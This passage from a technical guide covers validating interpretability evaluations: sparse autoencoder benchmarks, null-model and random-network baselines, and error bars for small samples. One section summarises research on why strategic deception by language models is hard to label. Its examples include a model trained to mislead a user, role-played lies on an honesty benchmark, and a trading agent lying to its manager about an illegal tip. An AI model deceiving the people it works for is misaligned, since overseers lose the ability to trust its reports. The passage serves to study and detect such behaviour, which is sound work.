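Sparse probing did best. Its correlation with the direction match was positive at every setting and weak on the single-feature negative control. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, while the direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore hardly distinguish a fairly good SAE from a very good one at that setting.

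At its usual setting of *N* = 10, TPP had almost no correlation with the direction match. The correlation rose at higher settings, but it was higher still for features that the SAEs were not supposed to have learned. TPP therefore doesn't mainly measure how well an SAE has recovered the features in this test.

SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At *N* = 50 and above, its correlation was negative, so better SAEs tended to score worse. One possible reason is that SCR always deletes a fixed number of latents. The oracle has one latent per feature, so nine of the ten deletions remove something other than the target feature. More of the deletions affect the target feature in an SAE that spreads it over many latents.

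Developers use SCR to judge whether an SAE has learned good features, and by that standard the oracle, a list of the true features, is perfect by construction. SCR can still be defended as a test of bias removal, since a trained SAE may be better than the oracle at removing a bias from a probe.

### How far the audit's verdict carries

These results depend partly on how the synthetic data was generated. When Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the data, SCR's correlation at the usual setting was 0.90 on the variant whose features varied more in strength and −0.10 on the one whose features appeared 1.5 times as often. He considers this difference too large to be noise, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

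TPP did better on the three variants, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.77, but these figures include the oracle and three damaged SAEs, which tend to raise a correlation. On the original data, including them raised TPP's correlation from −0.03 to 0.18. Researchers validating a score should therefore report the correlation among ordinary solutions separately. The correlation for the sparse probing negative control also rose to about 0.7 on two of the variants, apparently because a probe could detect the rarer features through latents for other features that occurred with them. A high result on a negative control can therefore reflect the data as well as the score.

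This evidence is stronger against SCR than against TPP, because SCR failed the oracle check, and that result doesn't depend on a correlation across a handful of SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both, partly because their scores at large *N* also fell as SAEs on a real language model received more training.

The damage check gave a different ranking of the measures. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent was active at the right times but had another latent's direction. He also tried random weights, adjusted to give the same number of active latents.

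| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only an SAE's encoder, so they can't detect wrong decoder directions, even if every one is wrong. Sparse probing still tracked the direction match in the synthetic test, presumably because training tends to improve the encoder and decoder together. That correlation applies to SAEs trained in the usual way. If a new training method produced a good encoder and a bad decoder, sparse probing would not reveal the problem. The correlation also can't support a claim about steering a model along an SAE's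 directions.

SCR and TPP did detect the shuffled decoder, though TPP's fall from 0.046 to 0.004 is not much larger than the 0.029 variation between repeated runs on the undamaged SAE. A developer who ran only this check would have trusted SCR over sparse probing. With only the synthetic data, the developer would have trusted sparse probing on properties it can't measure.

### A benchmark validated against a benchmark

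Validating a score against the truth takes effort, so researchers sometimes validate it against an established score. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is designed to measure SAE interpretability without a language model as a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories that GPT-4.1 wrote on 1,000 subjects. In one pair about a computer, one story describes an extremely powerful machine and the other a useless one.

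CE-Bench runs both stories through a language model and an SAE, and averages each latent's activity over each story. It then takes the largest difference in any latent's average between the two stories. It adds the largest departure of any latent from its average over the whole dataset, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how many latents are active.

Gulko and colleagues compared the results for 48 SAEs with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they call the "ground truth". The rank correlation was 0.71 and the Pearson correlation was 0.70. The two benchmarks put 77% of pairs of SAEs in the same order.

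How well CE-Bench tracks true interpretability is a separate question, and the formula for cosines answers it. The ordinary correlation between two lists of scores *is* a cosine. It is the cosine between the lists after subtracting the average from each. If A correlates 0.7 with B, and B correlates 0.7 with C, the correlation between A and C lies between

0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 and 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.

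The correlation between CE-Bench and SAEBench's score has been measured, but nobody has measured how well SAEBench's score correlates with the true interpretability of the SAEs. Even if we assume that correlation is as strong as 0.7, CE-Bench's own correlation with true interpretability could be anywhere from about zero to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1. With a correlation of 0.7 between CE-Bench and SAEBench's score, the correlation between SAEBench's score and true interpretability would have to exceed about 0.71.

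The extremes of the range are unlikely unless something pushes the scores towards them. A shared influence other than interpretability, possibly the number of active latents, could push them towards the lower end. Without the penalty for active latents, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was only 0.55. Gulko and colleagues added the penalty because sparser SAEs had looked more interpretable in their early experiments. If sparser SAEs are more interpretable, the penalty may have made CE-Bench a better measure of interpretability. But SAEBench's judge might score sparse SAEs higher for some other reason, and the penalty would then reproduce that bias.

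They also chose the penalty size and the rule of taking the largest value by looking for the best agreement on the same 48 SAEs, so the correlation of 0.71 is probably somewhat higher than new SAEs would give. Averaging over latents instead of taking the largest value gave a correlation of 0.58.

Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench, alongside other measures, as a filter that takes little compute during development. The evidence supports using it to predict SAEBench's interpretability score for SAEs like the 48 they tested. They could test a broader claim by running CE-Bench on the SAE with the shuffled decoder, but that SAE would score the same as the undamaged one because CE-Bench depends only on when latents are active.

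### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Matching an SAE's latents to human labels is a natural way to test whether it has learned concepts that people recognise, but, as with a difference of means, the match can reflect something that merely occurs alongside the labelled concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of image models and looked for the latents that best matched each label. The latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four pictures related to tennis, one of which had no visible ball. Balls and tennis courts often appear together, so a latent for tennis can match the "sports ball" label well.

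Labels can also be wrong or too fine. In a standard collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, the SAE latents for "orange upperparts" picked out birds with orange underparts. The latents for a striped breast picked out a bird that was clearly striped but labelled otherwise. Both cases lower the score, although the first seems to be the SAE's mistake and the second is a labelling error.

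Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit one attribute of a picture, so that they could separate a concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which, for example, a solid belly becomes striped. Their synCOCO dataset has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object disappears. If the "sports ball" latent responds to balls rather than their usual surroundings, it should switch off when the ball is gone and the tennis court remains.

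Their score is the net share of pairs in which the added attribute's latents switch on, minus the same net share for the removed attribute. The net share is the share of pairs in which the latents switch on minus the share in which they switch off. For example, if the latents for the added attribute "striped" switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, and the latents for the removed attribute "solid" switch off in 40% and never switch on, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, out of a maximum of 2. The maximum for synCOCO is 1 because its edits only remove things.

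The paired test sometimes disagreed with the label-matching results. For one SAE design on the bird pictures, label matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on the edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents, so more of them will match a label by coincidence, although Klotz and colleagues subtracted an untrained SAE's score to allow for this. The paired score was also almost zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, a check that several existing scores failed. One of those scores was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

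The edits are also proxies, and they can fail. For synCOCO, people checked every pair and rejected 36% of those that an automatic classifier had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier flagged. A blind check suggests that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty, so even a perfect SAE would score below the maximum.

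Edits can also change too much. Klotz and colleagues found that latents matched to attributes the edit should have left alone switched on or off in an average of 21% of cases for synCUB and 12% for synCOCO. They call this drift low, but 21% is a lot for a pair of images that should differ in only one attribute. We can't tell from these figures whether the SAE or the image generator is responsible. A useful control would be to run an image through the generator without requesting a change and count how many latents switch.

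Paired examples are still a stronger proxy than labels because they control for most of the features that happen to accompany a concept. The invented team could pair "Ana is sure that the shop shuts at six" with "Ana is unsure that the shop shuts at six", which keeps the speaker, subject and length the same. The sentences still differ in the word "unsure", so the team would also need examples that express doubt in other ways. It would still have to intervene on the direction to find out whether the model uses it.

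### Why deception is hard to label

People can look at a picture of a bird and say whether its belly is striped, but for some properties that matter to AI safety, nobody can confidently label a single example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses one such property, *strategic deception*, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires examples in which a model is deceiving and examples in which it is honest. The difference lies in what the model believes and intends, which is hard to establish for three reasons.

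A model may give a false answer as a trained reflex, without intending to deceive. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model then misleads Alice, but probably without aiming to make her believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door.

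Another problem is that a model may be role-playing rather than deceiving. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House and that there has been an incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it surrounded the answer with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK counts the reply as dishonest. But a novelist who writes a lie for a character isn't deceiving the reader, and the model may likewise have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common answers.

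The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning, whereas it dropped the MASK characters almost every time it was told to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie if the prompt has changed the model's belief about its identity.

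Researchers have tried several substitutes, which have similar problems. Looking for statements that the model believes to be false avoids the question of intent, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can also label an answer as deceptive if the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. This label is usually clear when it applies, but any deception without a stated plan then counts as honest, and a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising talk of deceiving people. Training a model to deceive provides more examples, but the Alice case shows that we can't tell what a model is trying to do from its training alone.

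We cannot build an oracle for deceptive intent without the labels we are missing. Negative controls are easier to find, and include honest mistakes, openly fictional dialogue and sincere statements based on false information in the prompt. If a detector reacts as strongly to these as to supposed deception, it is not detecting intent to deceive.

Researchers can test whether a model intends to mislead by varying what its listener knows. In one widely used test, a model plays a trading agent that may buy shares on an illegal tip and then lie to its manager about it. Researchers could tell the model that the manager already has a record of the tip. If the model tells the same lie, a reflex or a role is a more likely explanation than an attempt to mislead. If it stops lying, intent becomes more plausible, though a model playing a clever character might also change its story.

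Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that role-played lies look the same inside a model as real deception, but testing this requires examples of real deception, which are missing. A team whose detector works on MASK can say that it detects role-played lies in prompts like MASK's, and such a detector may already help explain why a model gave a false answer.

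## Comparing the result with random and simple baselines

A high score is evidence for a claim only if the same analysis would have produced a lower score had the claim been false. Researchers can check this by running the analysis on a *null model*, a system that lacks the claimed structure, and comparing the two scores.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In the best-known example, recounted in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested each of the many small volumes in a brain scan without correcting for the number of tests, and it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations.

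The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this untrained network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then examined the principal components at each layer, which are the directions along which the averages vary most. Some components correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

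Chance could explain the correlations. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes the significance threshold. If 600 combinations of layer and component are tested, about 30 should pass even if none is related to sentiment. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here raises the required correlation to about 0.22. According to the paper, its own weak correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

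The probe also succeeds for a reason that no correction removes. A random network still gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so "awful" and "delightful" push the average activation in different directions, and a probe can learn which is which. The information is in the activations, and testing more sentences would only make that more certain. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network works out sentiment, because the probe can predict sentiment from which words are in the review.

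### Which null model to use

Each null model destroys one thing and keeps the rest, so each answers a different question.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the analysis get this score when the labels mean nothing? |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Does the result depend on training at all? |
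| Random weights, but trained word vectors | What the network knows about single words | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One re-initialised block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random directions of the same length | The network and the size of the intervention | Would any push of this size have the same effect? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
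| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and some of the training | Had the structure appeared by this stage? |

A probe on the random BERT would probably score higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, because the real labels correlate with the words. But it can't beat a random-weights baseline, because the model's own weights are random. A researcher who reports only the shuffled-label comparison has ruled out luck and overfitting, but not the possibility that the words alone predict the sentiment.

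Several of these null models are quick to run. Shuffling labels or rotating activations does not require retraining the network, and often takes no more than one extra pass through it.

### A test against random networks

An appendix to the paper turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Build *B* null models, for example by drawing new random weights *B* times.
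3. Run the same analysis on each one. If the researcher picked the best layer of the trained network, the analysis has to pick the best layer of every null model too.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network. Call this number *k*.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a team trains a probe to detect whether a speaker is uncertain, and the probe is right on 78% of 200 new sentences. Half the speakers are unsure, so guessing would give 50%, and luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The team then trains the same kind of probe on 99 randomly initialised copies of the model. These probes average 75% accuracy, and seven of them reach 78% or more, so the *p*-value against this baseline is (1 + 7) / (99 + 1) = 0.08.

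The extra 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come eighth or higher 8% of the time. The number of null models also limits how strong the result can be, because *p* can't fall below 0.01 with 99 null models or below about 0.048 with 20.

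The difference in accuracy is the more useful figure. The probe scores 28 percentage points above guessing but just three above random networks, and only those three points could come from anything the model learned.

The paper applied the test to three real cases, using 100 random networks in each. The first used a trained BERT and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger study might have confirmed that lead.

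The second case was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag.

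In the third case, probes on a small language model, Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer their lead was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks, which is too large to be chance. But this ratio is large partly because the random networks hardly differ from one another, so a researcher should also report the gain in R².

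### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for SAEs pass the same check. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. In some versions they redrew every weight, in some they kept the trained word vectors, and in others they used the models' weights from before training.

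They scored 100 latents from each SAE with a form of automated interpretation that tests whether a latent's description identifies the words that activate it. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

Heap and colleagues also built a control that should fail, a trained model in which each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserve the identity of words. If an activation is the sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives the sum of a few new directions, which an SAE can find.

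A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar point after looking at three random-network features in the paper's appendix and finding that all three responded to a single token. The commenter also reported that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed part of them to the scoring procedure. A description such as "the word 'however'" is easy to write and check, so a latent for that word deserves a high interpretability score. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as a sign that the network learned something.

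Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay lower in random ones, so it distinguished the two where the interpretability score did not. Entropy is not enough on its own, because the control with meaningless word vectors also had high entropy. A latent that is both easy to describe and active on many different tokens is better evidence of learning than one that is only easy to describe.

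The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that sentences already consist of rare, meaningful units, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not appear as such a unit in the input. If random networks mostly pass on the structure of their input, they would then have less to pass on from a chess game. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks also create such structure. In one toy experiment, the outputs of a small random network were nearly as sparse for pure noise as for inputs built from planted features.

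They conclude that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Random networks test whether the structure comes from the network's training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, tests whether it comes from the SAE's training. The researchers kept the trained language model, but fixed part of each SAE at random values:

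- *Frozen decoder.* The directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder.* What each latent responds to is random. The SAE learns the latent's threshold and its direction.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 500 million tokens each. According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing on the RAVEL test (0.73 against 0.72).

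The detailed results, which cover one SAE design (BatchTopK) at layer 12 of Gemma, are less consistent. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
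| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 in the summary comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matched full training on both. Across models and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining differences could be real but too small to detect.

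The scores also have different floors. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing. The editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. One frozen baseline on Llama evidently failed to train, since it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Llama, then, the editing score barely separates a working SAE from a broken one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is also close to what an edit that does nothing could score.

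### Two readings of the frozen baselines

The result could mean that these scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned the model's features, or that SAEs learn very little. The paper's abstract leans towards the second reading, concluding that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The discussion section is more cautious and presents the findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

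The results with the soft-frozen decoder strongly support the first reading. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened its limit from a cosine of 0.8 to 0.95, which lets each direction turn by only 18 degrees, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of 0.8 or more to any particular feature. An SAE can therefore score well on editing without containing the exact directions of the model's features.

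The second reading needs more than this, because the baselines are only partly random. In a space this large, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This lets the soft-frozen SAE learn a good deal about the features. Even at the tighter limit of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

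Sparse probing and automated interpretation test only the encoder, which also learns freely in both baselines that restrict the decoder, so the frozen encoder is the more suitable baseline for those two scores. It did worse, reaching 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Learning clearly helps latents respond to recognisable things.

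These comparisons support the narrower conclusion about the scores. The argument that SAEs learned little depends more on the paper's synthetic experiment, where most designs recovered few of the planted features.

Researchers using these baselines should train all three alongside the new SAE, apply the same tests to each, and report the gap for each test separately. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. The way the random directions are drawn also matters. When Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the spread of the model's real activations, the frozen decoder's explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57. The invented team could do the same for steering. A direction drawn evenly from the whole space may barely affect the model, so one drawn from the space its activations occupy is a harder baseline to beat.

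Comparisons between dictionaries also need a random baseline. Agreement between two SAEs is commonly measured by pairing each direction in one with the closest direction in the other. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.34, so even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every such score with the score for random dictionaries. In its experiments with limited computing time, SAEs from different seeds could reconstruct well enough to seem fully trained while their directions agreed hardly more than random ones.

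### Simple baselines that use labels

A method can beat every null model and still be worse than a much simpler method. Researchers can fit a logistic regression or take a difference of means in a few minutes if they have labelled examples of the property they are looking for. A new method for the same job should do at least as well as these, or do something they can't, such as find properties nobody thought to label.

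Published comparisons of steering methods reach different conclusions. The title of the AxBench paper includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" (SAEs). *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of comic song lyrics about interpretability methods, mentions a reply whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Both titles could be right, because the reply's claim is true if SAEs win in even one setting.

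Whichever method is tuned more can score higher for that reason alone. The invented team tried 50 combinations of layer and steering strength and got a best score of 61. Suppose it then steers with a difference of means at one layer and one strength, and scores 53. The gap of eight could come entirely from the 49 extra attempts. For a fair comparison, the team should try the same 50 combinations with both methods, choose the best combination for each on the same items, and compare the two on new items. If they then score 56 and 55, the team has no reason to prefer the new method.

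Tuning methods equally can require different settings for each. Logistic regression needs its penalty on large weights adjusted, while a difference of means depends on which token's activations are averaged. Korznikov and colleagues trained their frozen SAEs with the same learning rate and other training settings as the full ones. Those settings may suit a full SAE better, which would favour full training. But they also reported the better of two ways of drawing the random values for each baseline, and used the best baseline for each score in their summary. Both choices favour the baselines. Readers can judge such effects if a study reports how many settings were tried for each method and who chose them.

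SAEs learn their dictionaries without labels, but researchers usually need labels to find the latent that matches a concept. If they use 1,000 labelled sentences to choose the latent, they should train the logistic regression baseline on the same 1,000.

### What beating a null model leaves open

Beating random networks shows that a result depends on training, but training gives a network many abilities at once. In the invented team's first set of sentences, the unsure speakers use longer sentences. A trained model may track sentence length better than a random one, so a probe that reads only length could beat all 99 random networks and get *p* = 0.01. Comparing with random networks can't reveal this error because they haven't learned to track either length or uncertainty. To test for it, the team needs sentences of equal length, or a trained model that tracks length but is known not to track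 uncertainty.

A steering direction raises the same problem. If it beats random directions, the model is sensitive to something in it, which might be uncertainty, negation or a general tendency to answer "no". The team still needs the unrelated questions about the shop's closing time to help tell these possibilities apart.

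## Deciding how many examples, seeds and models are enough

Even a fair comparison with a baseline can give the wrong result by chance, and more data helps only if it is the right kind. Testing a thousand prompts on one network can show in detail how that network behaves, but it still provides a sample of only one for a claim about language models in general.

Researchers therefore have to decide what their claim generalises over and count that.

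| The claim covers | Unit to count | What can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of a question | Templates | More items from the same templates |
| Data from a stated generator | Datasets with freshly drawn features | More samples from one dataset |
| The features in one dictionary | Features | More examples of each feature |
| A design of SAE | Trained SAEs | More evaluations of one SAE |
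| Language models | Models | More prompts on one model |

The hypothetical team's testable claim covered one model and items from new templates, so the unit to count is the template. The team would need a second model only if it dropped the words "in this model" from the claim.

A seed may determine which examples an evaluation draws, the starting weights of an SAE, or the starting weights of the language model. Researchers who report "five seeds" should say which of these varied.

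### Sixty-one out of a hundred

The team's best setting produced the predicted answer on 61 of 100 items. If the items were independent, the exact 95% interval for the true rate would be about 51% to 71%. This barely excludes 50%, the score of a model that always gives the same answer, and it isn't adjusted for the team having picked the best of 50 settings.

But the items come from 10 templates, with 10 items each. Suppose the numbers of correct items per template are 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 61, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If the items were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.5, and scores of 1 and 10 would be rare. Template wording evidently has a large effect on whether steering works.

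Scores like these correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between items from the same template. An item has about an 80% chance of success if another item from its template succeeded, and about a 30% chance if that other item failed.

The *design effect* measures how much this correlation inflates the variance of the total score. For templates with *m* items each and a correlation of *r*, it is

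1 + (*m* − 1)*r* = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

Dividing 100 by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 18 independent items. Eleven successes out of 18 is also 61%, with an exact interval of about 36% to 83%. Treating the ten template scores as the data gives a similar interval, 35% to 87%. The result is therefore compatible with steering having no effect.

Writing more items for the same 10 templates would barely increase the effective sample size. Even 100 items per template, or 1,000 in total, would give an effective sample of only 20, while a single item from each of 100 templates would give 100.

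### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by drawing true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulating many evaluation datasets for each. With 100 questions per dataset, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow.

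The formula assumes a normal distribution, which may be a poor fit for a small sample, especially if the true rate is near 0 or 1. It also estimates the spread from the same few observations, so a lucky run of successes makes the result look more certain than it is. For 19 successes in 20 trials, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, while the exact interval is 75% to nearly 100%.

The usual formula for error bars is most misleading when the score is perfect. Suppose the team asks 20 unrelated questions, such as when the shop shuts, and steering changes none of the answers. The formula then gives an error bar of zero width, which wrongly implies that steering is certain to have no side effects. If steering changed a share *q* of such answers, the chance of seeing no change in 20 independent trials would be (1 − *q*)²⁰. This is 5% when *q* is about 14%, so the team can say with 95%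 confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a change.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, both of which take a line or two of code. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For 61 out of 100, the choice hardly matters, and ignoring the templates is a much larger mistake. The usual formula gives about 51% to 71%, and the Wilson interval gives about 51% to 70%.

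Correcting for templates also becomes unreliable when there are few of them. In simulations with groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups contained the true value as often as they should. With ten templates, the range of 36% to 83% is therefore a rough guide.

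### Resampling the prompts behind a circuit

A circuit is a list of components, so there is no simple formula for its error bar. Researchers can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling the original prompts with replacement and repeating the whole search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with about a billion weights each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

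The average overlap was 0.56, which is what two circuits with 20 connections each would have if they shared about 14. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, and to 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Resampling leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts each time, so it may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with a new full-size sample.

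Part of the instability comes from differences between prompts. When the researchers measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the faster approximation that most studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Circuit searches then apply a cut-off, so a small change in a connection's average effect can add it to the circuit or remove it.

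Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. If the prompts come from templates, researchers should resample whole templates rather than individual prompts. Otherwise, nearly every resample will contain every template, and the circuit will look more stable than it is.

### Evaluating the same autoencoder again

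The same SAE can get different scores each time it is evaluated, because sampling examples and training probes both involve randomness. Chanin measured this noise by running the SAEBench metrics with five different seeds on one SAE with about 65,000 latents. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
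|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, newer version, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

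The last column answers a practical question: if somebody evaluates two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before chance is an unlikely explanation? Chanin puts the threshold at about 3.93 standard deviations, which he derives in three steps:

1. Both scores are noisy. If each has a standard deviation of *σ*, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, or about 1.41*σ*.
2. If *σ* were known, 95% of the differences between equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × 1.41*σ*, or about 2.77*σ*.
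3. But five runs give only a rough estimate of *σ*. The *t*-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, and 2.78 × 1.41 is about 3.93.

The threshold for TPP at *N* = 50 is almost as large as the average score. A difference of 0.01 is enough for the newer version of sparse probing.

The coefficient of variation is less useful for comparing measures. RAVEL's cause score and TPP at *N* = 500 both have a coefficient of 2.8%, but the RAVEL threshold is nearly twice as large. The coefficient is also misleadingly low for sparse probing, because guessing already scores 0.5, which raises the mean.

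Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations with three evaluations and about 1.5 with five. His text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula. He also found that the noise could differ by a factor of about two between SAEs, so a team working with a different SAE should measure that SAE's noise.

### Training again

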